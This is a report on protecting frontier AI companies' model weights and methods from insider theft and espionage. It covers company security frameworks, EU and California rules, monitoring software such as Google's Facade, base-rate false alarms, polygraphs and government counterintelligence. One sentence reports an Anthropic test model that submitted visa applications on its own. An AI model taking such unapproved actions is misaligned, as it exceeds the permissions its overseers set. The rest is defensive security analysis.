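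The RAND report is based on the judgment of 20 experts and a literature search, not on tests of real companies. The experts agreed on basic measures and on the importance of insider threats. Several from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, but most of those from intelligence agencies thought them essential against a state. Each group may have been recommending the measures it knew best.

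### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise

Anthropic has been unusually explicit about which insiders it does not promise to stop. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a set of protections, called ASL-3, that the company put into effect in May 2025. That month it also changed the security standard to exclude "sophisticated insiders" and all insiders working under a state's influence. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's influence.

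The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains why. The standard was meant mainly to keep people from using AI to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic thought large numbers of people were more likely to get unrestricted access by tricking the model than by stealing it, and that the few employees able to steal it added little to that danger. This is a reasonable argument about terrorism, but a foreign government may want the weights for other purposes. A company could therefore meet the standard and still be unable to stop a researcher the MSS had recruited.

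In the current policy, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve those protections. It also recommends stricter ones for any company whose models can fully automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. Such a company should show that even malicious insiders with the most access, including the chief executive, could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. The company would probably need security of roughly SL4. But these recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own.

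OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes encrypted weights, approval by several people and limits on how fast staff can query unreleased models. OpenAI also screens and trains employees and contractors, monitors for unusual activity and restricts outbound data by default. The framework does not say how many people must approve a request, how low the limits are or which insiders might defeat these controls. In April 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised the company for not saying which attackers it planned to withstand. Publishing exact limits could help a thief, but OpenAI could name the classes of attacker it plans to withstand without that risk.

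Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls for "Security Level 2+" for Google DeepMind models with dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks. This is SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-funded criminals, which may include a dedicated insider-risk team and background checks for people with sensitive access. Google recommends SL3 for models that have substantially sped up AI development, and SL4 for models that can fully replace its research teams, provided the whole industry does the same.

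Google does not list any excluded insiders. It says that background checks and access restrictions are enough for now to deal with employees who might misuse a model's dangerous abilities, which is a different problem from theft. The framework lets Google accept weaker security than it recommends, for example if other companies protect similar models no better. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, welcomes the new level but finds that the framework still depends on Google's own judgment, with little external accountability.

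### What the EU code and California law require

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must say which attackers they intend to stop, and these must include insiders. For unreleased models, the code calls for encrypted weights, a register of every place the company stores them and regular reviews of who has access. It also calls for background checks on people who could read or change the weights, and training in recognising insider threats. Companies may use other measures that achieve the same aims.

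The code does not require SL5. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a template in July 2025 to help companies write frameworks that follow the code. The template uses RAND's SL3 goals as a minimum, which would protect better against an ordinary dishonest employee than against one backed by a foreign intelligence service.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish and follow a framework. The framework must explain how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. The law doesn't specify a level of security or particular measures such as background checks, so each company largely sets its own standard, and the state can fine it for not meeting that standard.

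The two also differ on which thefts a company must report. The EU code treats a theft of model weights as a serious incident, which a company normally has to report to the authorities within five days. Under SB 53, stolen weights count as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death or injury, so a spy could copy a Californian company's model without triggering that part of the law.

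Both sets of rules concentrate on weights, so a company could follow them closely and still lose its training methods to an employee who remembers them.

### Does compartmentation hide dangers?

Many researchers object that compartmentation slows their work. One team may unknowingly repeat another's failed experiment, and a new employee may not know whom to ask. Will DePue, the former OpenAI researcher, made a similar complaint about security in general.

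The objection about safety is more serious, because colleagues cannot spot a danger in work they are not allowed to see. The physicist Richard Feynman described a case from the Manhattan Project in a 1975 lecture. The Army had kept the physics from workers who purified uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, so they did not know that water can let a much smaller amount of uranium sustain a chain reaction. They were storing the material in ways that could have caused a deadly accident. A visiting scientist from Los Alamos noticed, and Feynman was sent to explain the danger. Similarly, an AI safety researcher who does not know how a model was trained may misjudge why it behaves badly.

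Defenders of compartmentation reply that a company can hide methods without hiding risks. It can give safety reviewers access to several compartments, share test results more widely than training details, and let outside experts read the full record. The Oak Ridge case partly supports them, since the workers needed a few facts about storage, not the design of the bomb. But someone must first realise which facts others need, and at Oak Ridge that happened by luck.

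Anthropic's policy shows how a company might try to balance the two. Until July 2026, it required the company to share its full risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance. Anthropic now has to share them with at least 200 employees, and gives everyone else with that clearance a version with as little removed as possible. It cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information as reasons for the change. The policy also provides for outside reviewers in some cases and lets employees report suspected breaches anonymously.

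Two hundred readers from different teams would probably make it hard for managers to hide a serious problem, but the policy does not say how Anthropic will choose the readers. Each additional reader is also another person an intelligence service could recruit.

The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted mostly agreed that strict controls work but are costly. They disagreed about whether the secrets were valuable enough to justify the cost. A company can control some secrets more strictly than others. It can lock up its weights tightly, because few people need to copy them, and keep only its most valuable methods in compartments, while leaving most research open to colleagues.

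## Detecting insiders and the problem of false alarms

Some staff need access to a company's secrets to do their work, so companies monitor how staff use files as well as limiting who can open them. Because very few employees are spies, even accurate monitoring software flags far more innocent people than guilty ones.

### What monitoring software records

User activity monitoring means recording and analysing what staff do on a company's computers to find signs of theft or misuse. Programs on laptops and servers typically log when people sign in, which files they open, copy or print, which devices they plug in and what they send outside the company. Some products also take screenshots or record every keystroke. The company may combine these logs with records from its office doors.

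Security staff write rules for behaviour they know is dangerous. A rule might raise an alert when someone copies 500 files to a USB drive or signs in from two countries within an hour. Rules are easy to explain, but they detect only behaviour that someone anticipated, and an employee who learns the limit can avoid an alert by staying below it.

Many products for detecting insiders estimate what is normal for each person and look for departures from it. Someone who usually opens 30 documents a day and suddenly opens 3,000 will stand out. This method misses an employee who takes one very valuable document, and it can flag an engineer who has just changed teams and has a lot to read.

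### How Google scores unusual access

*Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Google has used since 2018. The system records who opens which documents, database tables and internal web pages, but not their contents. It represents each of these items by the people who have opened it before. It represents each employee mainly by their colleagues, such as the people they meet, the people whose code they review and the people who share their manager.

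Known cases of theft are too rare to train software on, so Google's engineers train Facade on a year of ordinary records. They match each employee's profile with files that the employee really opened, and then with files that only other people opened. The software learns to tell the real matches from the false ones. In effect, it ranks each event by this ratio:

P(this kind of file, given this kind of employee) ÷ P(this kind of file)

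Suppose that one in 10,000 of all file openings at a company involves a chip design. If the rate among chip engineers is one in 100, the ratio of their rate to the company-wide rate is 100, and the event is unremarkable. If the rate among advertising staff is one in a million, the ratio is 0.01, and the event gets a high suspicion score. Because the score depends on this ratio, a file that hardly anyone opens is not suspicious in itself.

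Facade discards an odd event if several people with similar colleagues did much the same thing at about the same time, since they probably had a shared business reason. It then adds up each person's most unusual actions over the past seven days and ranks everyone. Security analysts investigate the people at the top of the list, checking each person's role, team and projects for an innocent explanation.

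To test the system, 15 Google employees volunteered to spend two weeks looking for secrets outside their normal work. Some went after AI research, including unpublished papers, source code and model weights. At ten investigations a day, analysts would have investigated three or four of the 15. The test was unusually realistic because the volunteers' activity was mixed with that of more than 100,000 other employees. But the volunteers were not spies, and Kantchelian and colleagues assumed that analysts would recognise an attacker whenever they investigated one.

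Ten investigations a day is very few for a company of that size, but it comes to 3,650 a year. Even if Google had 20 active spies and analysts found them all, more than 99% of the investigations would be of innocent people.

Facade cannot detect someone who steals files that are relevant to their own job, and Google relies on other defences for that. This is a serious gap, because intelligence services usually choose researchers for the files they can already open. The gap may partly explain why Google took so long to notice Linwei Ding's uploads, though it is not publicly known how Facade scored his activity.

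### Why most flagged employees are innocent

The base rate is the share of staff who are spies or thieves. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees and five of them are stealing secrets, a base rate of one in 1,000. Its software flags 90% of the thieves and 1% of everyone else. The innocent people it flags are false positives.

- Thieves flagged: 0.90 × 5 = 4.5
- Innocent people flagged: 0.01 × 4,995 = about 50
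- Share of flagged people who are guilty: 4.5 ÷ (4.5 + 50) = about 8%

This is an application of Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of guilt once an alert has appeared:

P(guilty | flagged) = [P(flagged | guilty) × P(guilty)] ÷ [P(flagged | guilty) × P(guilty) + P(flagged | innocent) × P(innocent)]

The vertical bar means "given that". Although the software classifies 99% of the staff correctly, 11 of every 12 people it flags are innocent, because innocent employees outnumber guilty ones 999 to 1.

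The alert is still useful because it raises the chance that a particular employee is a thief from 0.1% to 8%. That is enough to justify a discreet look at the logs, but not a suspension.

The 1% error rate also applies to only one round of checks. If the company repeats the check every month and each month's errors are unrelated, the software will flag about 570 innocent people at least once in a year. In practice it would probably flag a smaller group of people repeatedly, because someone with an unusual job looks unusual every month.

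### Adding a second review

The company can ask an analyst to review everyone the software flags. Suppose the analyst uses different evidence and confirms the suspicion for 90% of the guilty people and 5% of the innocent ones. About 4.05 thieves and 2.5 innocent people remain under suspicion on average, so the share who are guilty rises to about 62%. But the software missed an average of 0.5 thieves and the analyst wrongly cleared another 0.45, so the company now misses about one thief in five.

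No company knows its true base rate, and the results depend heavily on it:

| Thieves among 5,000 staff | Share guilty after the software's alert | Share guilty after the analyst's review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 24% |
| 5 | 8% | 62% |
| 50 | 48% | 94% |

The improvement also depends on the analyst's mistakes being independent of the software's. An engineer who has just changed teams may open hundreds of unfamiliar files, and an analyst who looks only at the log the software used may become suspicious for the same reason the software did. If the analyst confirms the alerts for half of the innocent people instead of 5%, about 25 of them remain alongside the four thieves, and only 14% of the people remaining are guilty. If the analyst confirms every alert, the review achieves nothing and the share stays at 8%.

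Companies can make the review more independent by giving the analyst other evidence, such as the employee's current assignments, and by hiding the software's score until the analyst has reached a view. A second program that analyses the same logs helps much less, because it is likely to be wrong about the same people.

### The critical path

Some of the other evidence comes from people's lives and behaviour outside the computer logs. Colleagues may notice unexplained money, unreported foreign travel or an angry dispute with a manager. The best-known attempt to organise such signs is the critical path, a model that Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, set out in a CIA journal in 2015. It has four elements:

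- Predispositions: problems that a person brings to the job, such as alcoholism, a history of breaking rules or ties to a hostile group.
- Stresses: events such as a bereavement, debt or a bad performance review.
- Concerning behaviours: security breaches, quarrels with colleagues or other conduct that people at work can see.
- Poor organisational responses: managers ignore the behaviour, or react so harshly that they make things worse.

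According to the model, the risk of a hostile act grows as these accumulate, usually in roughly that order. Very few employees go through all four, and good management can stop someone who has.

Shaw and Sellers draw on studies of people who were caught. In one study of 24 convicted American spies, 20 had problems with alcohol. In a 2010 study, 92% of the insiders had at least one bad experience at work before giving secrets to a foreign government. Shaw and Sellers also describe a company that dismissed its chief information officer for monitoring executives' communications. Several years later he hacked the company, and said his motive was the humiliating way security staff had treated him.

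These figures do not show how well the model would pick out a spy, because they include no comparison with loyal employees. Suppose that half of all loyal employees also had a bad experience at work in the same period. Learning that someone had such an experience would then raise the chance that they were a thief from one in 1,000 to only about one in 540. The studies also leave out uncaught spies, who may have been calmer and better behaved.

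Some of the signs are also unfair to particular groups. Shaw and Sellers count emigration from an area associated with an adversary, and family visits there, as possible indicators of risk, so a Chinese-born researcher could look risky before doing anything.

In *The prince of insiders*, Whitty, Ruddy and colleagues (2024) studied court documents from 86 cases of intellectual property theft, almost all American, and found many different sequences of events rather than a single path. Thieves often travelled abroad, gave presentations to rivals and approached several possible buyers. Many stayed in their jobs after the first theft and stole again. Some photographed documents, which software that monitors only computer activity would miss.

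The thieves also tended to be charming and manipulative rather than disgruntled, according to Whitty and colleagues. This finding is weak because GPT-4 rated the personalities of 29 thieves from quotations in court documents, and lawyers and investigators had chosen those quotations for other purposes. Some of the sequences also rest on only three or four cases. Researchers often travel and give presentations, so these signs would flag a large part of an AI company's staff. They are more useful when combined with something less ordinary, such as a business the employee has hidden.

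Whitty and colleagues recommend continuous checks on staff instead of annual ones. The US Defense Personnel and Security Research Center was more cautious about psychological screening. In 2019 it concluded that personality and mental health matter to insider risk, but that it was too early to screen every applicant to the Defense Department.

Security teams nevertheless like the critical path. In *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk*, Shaw reports that more than 2,000 practitioners have been trained in it, and calls it a "useful heuristic". Shaw has helped develop scoring tools based on the model, including software that searches people's messages for anger and blame. Such software would probably miss the charming thieves whom Whitty and colleagues describe.

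The model is more convincing as advice to managers than as a way to find spies. A manager who helps an employee with debts or a drinking problem does some good even if the employee would never have stolen anything.

### The polygraph

A polygraph records bodily responses such as heart rate, breathing and sweating while an examiner asks questions. The examiner then judges whether the person is lying. But an honest person who is afraid of failing the test can react the same way as a liar.

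The most influential assessment is the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). Its authors imagined testing 10,000 government employees, ten of whom were spies, and assumed that the test was more accurate than the research justified. The examiners could choose how strong a reaction counted as a failure:

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
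| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Innocent people who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Innocent people who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Share of those who fail who are spies | 0.5% | 5% |

With the sensitive setting, one in every 200 people who fail is a spy. With the strict setting, most of the spies keep their jobs and can point to a test they have passed. Doctors face a similar problem when they screen for a rare disease, but they can often follow up with a more accurate test. The council pointed out that no such test exists to follow up a polygraph. It advised agencies that still used the polygraph to treat a failure only as a reason to investigate further.

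The council relied on 57 studies, all about specific incidents, usually mock crimes. Polygraphs did much better than chance in those studies, but they are probably less accurate for general screening, where the questions are vaguer. A person who is asked "Did you ever reveal classified information?" may not know what counts. A trained spy may also be able to control the reactions the machine measures. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed two polygraph tests while he was spying for Moscow.

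*Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019) reviewed the evidence on the main polygraph method for questioning criminal suspects. It concluded that the quality of the research had barely improved and that the council's findings still stood, although supporters of the polygraph put its accuracy at 90% or more.

The case for the polygraph rests mainly on what people admit when they take one. The Federation of American Scientists reported Defense Department figures showing 3,903 admissions of misconduct in 2010–11, from minor security breaches to serious crimes. The department said it would not otherwise have learned of most of them. The council also thought polygraphs could deter people from breaking the rules. But both benefits depend on people believing that the test works, and officials who share that belief may relax other precautions.

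After the council's report, the US Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, cut its polygraph screening from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. American intelligence agencies still use the test to screen staff. NPR's *The FBI and other agencies are using polygraphs to find leakers* (2025) reported that the FBI and the departments of defence and homeland security were also using it to find people who talk to journalists. That October the Pentagon was planning random tests at its headquarters, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon plans widespread random polygraphs, NDAs to stanch leaks* (2025).

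In 2026 the Pentagon gave polygraph tests to roughly 50 members of the Joint Staff during a leak investigation (Loving, 2026, *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests*). Sources told CBS News that nobody had failed the questions about leaks (*Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information*). The council's sensitive setting would fail about eight of 50 innocent people, so it would be very unlikely to produce this result. A setting that fails fewer people could easily produce it, but would probably let a leaker pass too. The result is therefore weak evidence that none of the 50 was responsible. Brian O'Neill, who worked for the CIA for 27 years, warns in *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers* (2026) that the tests can seem to offer more certainty than they do.

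AI companies in the United States can rarely use polygraphs. A 1988 federal law bars most private employers from requiring or requesting polygraph tests, with a narrow exception for investigating a specific loss such as a theft. Some businesses elsewhere face fewer restrictions. *Building a second-opinion tool for classical polygraph* describes banks that test job applicants and regularly retest employees in sensitive posts.

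### The CERT dataset

Companies rarely publish records of real thefts, so most researchers test their detection software on invented ones. The most popular test data are the CERT datasets from Carnegie Mellon University, which simulate the computer activity of a company's staff. In one scenario, according to *Deep Learning for Insider Threat Detection* (2020), employees use a thumb drive to steal data before they leave the company. The datasets also include a personality score for each imaginary employee.

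*Insight-LLM* (2025) gives the size of two versions of the dataset. Version r4.2 covers 1,000 employees and almost 33 million actions over about 18 months. Experts added 7,316 malicious actions by 70 of the employees. Version r5.2 has 2,000 employees, 99 of them malicious. About 7% of the employees in r4.2 are malicious, a base rate 70 times as high as in the 5,000-person example. Software that performs well on r4.2 could produce mostly false alarms at a real company.

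The innocent employees in CERT are also too predictable. Kantchelian and colleagues point out that the dataset's creators generated normal behaviour by random sampling, whereas real staff do odd things for many reasons. Detectors tested on CERT may therefore raise many more false alarms in real workplaces than in tests. *Chimera* (2025) adds that the text in CERT's logs has little meaning, which makes it a poor test of software that analyses language. The TWOS dataset recorded real people, but they were taking part in a competition and worked at all hours.

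### Detectors based on language models

Researchers have recently tried using language models to read the logs. In theory, a model could flag an email and a file transfer that together suggest a theft, even if neither is suspicious alone.

*DMFI* (2025) reports some of the best results. Its retrained models detected about 93% of the malicious activity in CERT r4.2, with a false-positive rate of 0.9%, and did almost as well on r5.2. These rates are close to those in the example of the 5,000-person company, so if they held for real employees at the same base rate, only about one flagged person in ten would be guilty. Kantchelian and colleagues say that a false-positive rate of about 1% would be unacceptable at Google.

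Fewer false alarms usually mean missing more thieves. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) describes a system that combines several kinds of log and was tested on part of CERT r4.2, a synthetic dataset. The system cut false alarms from about 80 a day to about six. One of the simpler detectors used for comparison raised fewer than one false alarm every two days but detected almost nobody. The paper wrongly describes CERT as a real company's data, so its results are weaker evidence about actual workplaces than it suggests.

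*An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) used a language model to write computer log messages, 1% of which imitated the activity of a malicious employee. It then tested whether language models could detect the malicious messages. Using invented logs avoids exposing real people's data, but a model may recognise a theft that a model invented more easily than one that a person has tried to hide.

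*OrgForge-IT* (2026) introduces another artificial dataset of 2,904 records, about 96% of them harmless. It includes signs that CERT lacks, such as suspicious logins and attempts to trick colleagues. Some language models with the same overall score for identifying culprits accused innocent employees at very different rates, which made some of them unusable. A company that chooses a detector by its overall score could therefore pick an unusable one.

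Language models can also explain their suspicions to a human reviewer, but *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) found that explanations of what drives such detectors often fail to hold up. The researchers repeated one promising result three times with retrained versions of the same model and once with a different model, and confirmed it in only one of the four tests. An analyst who accepts a detector's fluent explanation has not independently checked its suspicion.

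None of these studies tested its software on real spies or thieves. The Facade experiment comes closest because it used a real company's activity. Facade detected about a quarter of the volunteers, compared with more than 90% of the culprits in the best CERT results. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is a good reason to distrust sales claims based on artificial data.

### Privacy and trust

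American law lets employers monitor their own computer systems quite freely, especially if staff have agreed to it. Since 2022, New York has required private employers to give new staff written notice of electronic monitoring. In the European Union, an employer must have a lawful reason to monitor staff and may collect only the data it needs for that purpose. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Romania in the case of an engineer whose employer had read his private messages. It found that the Romanian courts had not properly checked whether the employer had warned him or could have used a less intrusive method.

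Heavy monitoring may also encourage the behaviour it is meant to prevent. Harvard Business Review's *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (2022) describes two studies by Chase Thiel and other management researchers. They first surveyed more than 100 American employees. Monitored employees were more likely to ignore instructions, damage property, steal office supplies and work slowly on purpose, according to Advisory Board (2022). This could mean that employers monitor badly behaved staff more closely, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They gave 200 people a set of tasks and a chance to cheat, and the half who were told they were under surveillance cheated more.

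The researchers' explanation is that people under surveillance feel less responsible for their own conduct. But cheating on a short task is very different from selling secrets to the MSS, so the experiment does not show that monitoring turns anyone into a spy. A more likely danger is that employees who resent being monitored stop reporting suspicious approaches, or become more willing to listen to an intelligence officer who flatters them.

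The effects of monitoring also depend on how managers use the information. Thiel, McClean and colleagues (2024), in *Surveilling Employees Erodes Trust*, found that performance fell and misconduct rose when supervisors used monitoring to control people, but that the effects were not the same when they used it to help people improve. Thiel told BRINK, a business news site, that employees react less badly when they think they are treated fairly.

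Staff are likely to lose trust if managers use security tools for other purposes. The FBI used polygraphs to ask senior agents whether they had ever disparaged its director, Kash Patel, according to Axios' *Trump's paranoid security state* (2025). Employees who expect such questions have good reason to avoid the security department.

### The case for monitoring

Other studies found that people behave better when they think someone is checking. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators* describes an experiment at a telemarketing company that paid bonuses for pledges and deducted any that turned out to be false. When the company made its checks look weaker than they were, cheating increased, though many callers stayed honest. IT Business Edge's *Big Brother Brings Big Benefit and Big Questions to the Workplace* reports research on a restaurant chain whose staff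 behaved better and worked harder under electronic surveillance. Like Thiel's studies, these concern petty dishonesty, and a spy who faces blackmail may be harder to deter.

The logs are also useful after a theft, as Google's were in Ding's case. Without them, a company that suspects a leak may have to rely on rumours about who seems disloyal. The logs can clear an innocent employee by showing that he or she never opened the stolen file.

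A company can get these benefits without watching everything. Google says that Facade excludes personal accounts, general web browsing and private meetings, and that the company checks whether the system flags some groups of employees too often. An AI company could log every access to model weights and its most secret methods while leaving most chat messages alone. Staff would probably find this easier to accept than keystroke recording, and analysts would have fewer irrelevant alerts to read.

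False alarms are also much less harmful if the response is mild. An analyst can often resolve an alert by checking a project list, without the employee or their manager hearing about it. If a question remains, the company can ask the employee about the files before it suspends anyone. It could also tell staff each year how many alerts it investigated and how many were innocent, so they know an alert is not an accusation.

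## What governments do to protect AI companies and universities

Intelligence agencies sometimes know that an MSS officer has put an engineer on a list of people to recruit, because they intercept foreign officers' messages or have sources among them. The engineer's company can't learn this from its logs, though they can show that the engineer opened an unusual file. Governments can also prosecute spies, impose sanctions and attach conditions to research grants. AI companies mostly get advice and offers of help, while universities that take public money also have to follow rules.

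### How a defensive briefing works

A defensive briefing is a private warning from a security service to a person or company that a foreign service is targeting them. In the United States, the FBI usually gives it. An agent describes the approach the target can expect, explains what the foreign service seems to want and leaves a number to call. The agent may also ask for help, as the FBI did when it asked GE Aviation to help deceive the MSS officer Xu Yanjun.

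In about 2015, the FBI gave one of the few briefings that have become public. It warned Eric Swalwell, a Democratic congressman, about Christine Fang, a Chinese woman who had helped raise money for his campaign and whom officials suspected of working for the MSS. Swalwell broke off contact, and officials did not accuse him of wrongdoing. A briefing like this takes few resources and can end a recruitment attempt early. But the target's sudden silence can alert the spy, so investigators who are still collecting evidence have a reason to delay the briefing.

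People who receive a briefing may wonder whether the FBI is also investigating them, and an engineer with family in China might reasonably worry about this. In August 2016 the bureau sent an agent to a security briefing for Donald Trump's presidential campaign partly to observe Michael Flynn, an adviser it was investigating. The Justice Department's inspector general later warned that this could damage trust in such briefings.

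Classification limits what a government agent can tell a company. Suppose the NSA intercepts a message in which an MSS officer names an engineer. Repeating the name could reveal that the NSA reads the officer's messages, so officials may release only a vaguer warning that a Chinese service is interested in the company's training team. If the team has 200 members, each has a one in 200 chance of being the officer's target. The company can brief the whole team but has no grounds for investigating anyone in particular.

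Giving a few executives security clearances lets them read an agency's fuller report, but they still can't explain to an uncleared manager why an engineer should lose access to a project. They also can't easily check whether the agency has interpreted its evidence correctly.

### Published guidance

Public guidance reaches companies that no agency has time to brief. In the United States, much of it comes from the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, part of ODNI. In July 2024, the center warned technology start-ups about foreign investors who hide their ownership or ask for sensitive data before investing. In late October 2026, a few weeks after the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, the center issued a bulletin to business leaders.

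In Britain, MI5 advises companies through its National Protective Security Authority, which runs a campaign called Think Before You Link about false profiles on networking sites. MI5 also works with its partners in the Five Eyes, Britain's intelligence alliance with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In October 2023 the heads of the five countries' security services appeared together in California and published principles for young technology companies. They advised founders to learn about the threats they face and to protect their workplaces, products, partnerships and expansion abroad.

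A start-up with no security staff can use this advice immediately, but much of it repeats what a careful company already does. The agencies have published little evidence that it changes readers' behaviour.

### What NSPM-11 offers AI companies

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the defence and energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to form partnerships with "willing" companies within 120 days (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, section 4(c)). The agencies may share intelligence about threats, help to vet staff and improve the physical and cyber security of data centres. They may also work with companies to stage mock attacks on AI systems, and support security research that companies cannot do alone.

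The memorandum also mentions technical support like that given to defence contractors. The NSA already offers many contractors free services, such as a filter that blocks connections to known malicious websites. Extending these services to AI companies would be relatively easy. Vetting is harder to arrange, and the memorandum does not explain it. An agency could, for example, check job applicants against intelligence records that employers are not allowed to see, but it might then be unable to tell the company why it objected to someone.

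The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* stresses that the partnerships are voluntary, so companies can refuse. Agencies can also choose what help to offer, because the White House text says only that partnerships "may include" each kind. The text makes the work depend on available funds and gives nobody a legal right to assistance.

The deadline was October 3, 2026. Section 4(c) does not require agencies to announce the partnerships or name the companies, and both sides may prefer secrecy. The public record therefore does not make clear whether the agencies met the deadline or what any company has received.

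The section names only one threat, distillation, which The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* calls the section's explicit concern. It does not mention the FBI, which leads counterintelligence inside the United States. Recent executive orders on quantum computing do instruct the FBI and the intelligence agencies to protect quantum research from foreign spies. DiMolfetta reported that, as of July, the White House had not created an equivalent counterintelligence framework for AI.

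### The Super Intelligence Force

In October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House body on advanced AI. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), it will consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and infrastructure providers. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force adopted its charter on October 15 and has until mid-February 2027 to decide how the government should handle advanced AI.

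The force plans a system for AI companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and attempts to bypass their models' safeguards. Its leaders told companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but their first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. A voluntary accord that Trump and six AI companies signed in September covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

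A shared reporting system could help against spies, because an intelligence officer who fails to recruit someone at Google may try Anthropic next, and neither company would see the pattern on its own. But the force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, so the system may deal more with misbehaving AI than with foreign recruitment.

### The strike force and the new task force

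The Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which began in February 2023, was the American government's main unit for prosecuting technology theft. It brought together investigators and 14 US attorneys' offices in 12 metropolitan regions, according to the Justice Department's *Justice and Commerce Departments Announce Creation of Disruptive Technology Strike Force*. The Commerce Department contributed its knowledge of export controls, which was useful because the theft of a chip design may also involve an illegal export.

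The strike force announced its first five cases that May. Matthew Olsen, then head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, said that two were against networks that allegedly bought technology for Russia's military and intelligence services. Two others accused former software engineers of stealing source code to market to Chinese competitors. The American Institute of Physics pointed out that none of the five involved academics, unlike many cases under the department's earlier China Initiative. The strike force also coordinated the 2024 indictment of Linwei Ding.

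The strike force had brought 25 criminal cases by the end of 2024, according to an IANS report on the December 2026 New York Times investigation. Six people told the Times that the Trump administration later disbanded it. The newspaper said in a subheading that the administration had shown "little interest" in the problem. A White House official replied that the administration had taken "a series of enforcement, counterintelligence and policy actions" to protect American technology.

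In the quoted reply, the official does not say whether the strike force still exists, but enforcement has continued. In May the chief federal prosecutor for Silicon Valley, Craig Missakian, called foreign theft of trade secrets one of his top priorities, according to Bloomberg Law's *Silicon Valley Prosecutor Targets Foreign Corporate Spying* (2026). His office later charged Alfozan and Igor D'iu. The government also imposed its first sanctions under a 2022 law on intellectual property theft, as Steptoe's *FBI Warns of Evolving Tactics in Trade Secret Theft and Economic Espionage* describes, and later used that law against Ding's company. Disbanding the strike force may still have made it harder for prosecutors and export officials to work together. The 25 cases don't show how much has been lost, since other offices might have brought some of them anyway.

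The Justice Department announced its Super Intelligence Task Force on November 5, 2026. According to Dille's *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (2026), it coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI and is the department's main link to the White House force. J News Network's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists its targets as foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies that use AI to commit fraud or other crimes. It therefore does not directly replace the strike force, which dealt with people who stole or smuggled technology.

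On December 3 the Justice Department published guidance on how prosecutors will judge AI companies' efforts to obey the law. Prosecutors consider these efforts when deciding whether to charge a company and what penalty to seek. In *Department of Justice Super Intelligence Task Force Issues Guidance for Corporate Compliance* (2026), one of the task force's leaders urges companies to limit what AI agents may do, monitor their effects and accept independent testing. The guidance treats AI companies as possible offenders, although they are usually the victims in espionage cases.

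Congress may also make spies easier to convict. *Congress takes aim at familiar foil in US economic espionage prosecutions* (Ritti, 2026) reports that lawmakers are considering changes to the Economic Espionage Act, and that nearly three decades of cases show how hard it is to prove more than ordinary theft. A weaker requirement to prove a link to a foreign state might have saved Ding's espionage convictions, but it could also expose people who had no foreign state in mind to 15-year sentences.

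### Whether the FBI has enough people

Press reports have described a shortage of counterintelligence staff at the FBI, which the bureau denies. One reason for concern is that the FBI moved nearly a quarter of its agents to immigration enforcement in 2025, according to figures Senator Mark Warner released that October. The figures did not show how many of those agents had previously worked on espionage.

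In July 2026 the FBI announced 113 arrests of foreign spies and a 53% increase in counterintelligence arrests, according to Legis1 (2026). These figures are evidence against the claim that its counterintelligence work has collapsed. But an arrest can follow years of investigation, so the total may partly reflect staffing before the transfers. It also excludes warnings to companies and inquiries that never lead to an arrest, which an AI company might miss most. Outsiders can't easily check either side's claim because the bureau's public budget combines counterintelligence with counterterrorism.

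### What former officials told Congress

Four former officials discussed these problems at a House Intelligence Committee hearing on July 21, 2026. Frank Cilluffo, who worked on homeland security for President George W. Bush, said the MSS would now be looking at the companies that build the most advanced AI models. He argued that counterintelligence has to protect whoever "holds the keys", including private companies. H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, said the long campaign against terrorism after 2001 had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese spies.

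Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said AI could help detect human spies. He also criticised Trump's looser limits on chip exports to China and called for much tougher action against chip smuggling. Seth Jones, a former official at US Special Operations Command, warned that many individual states were poorly equipped to track Chinese spying, DiMolfetta reported.

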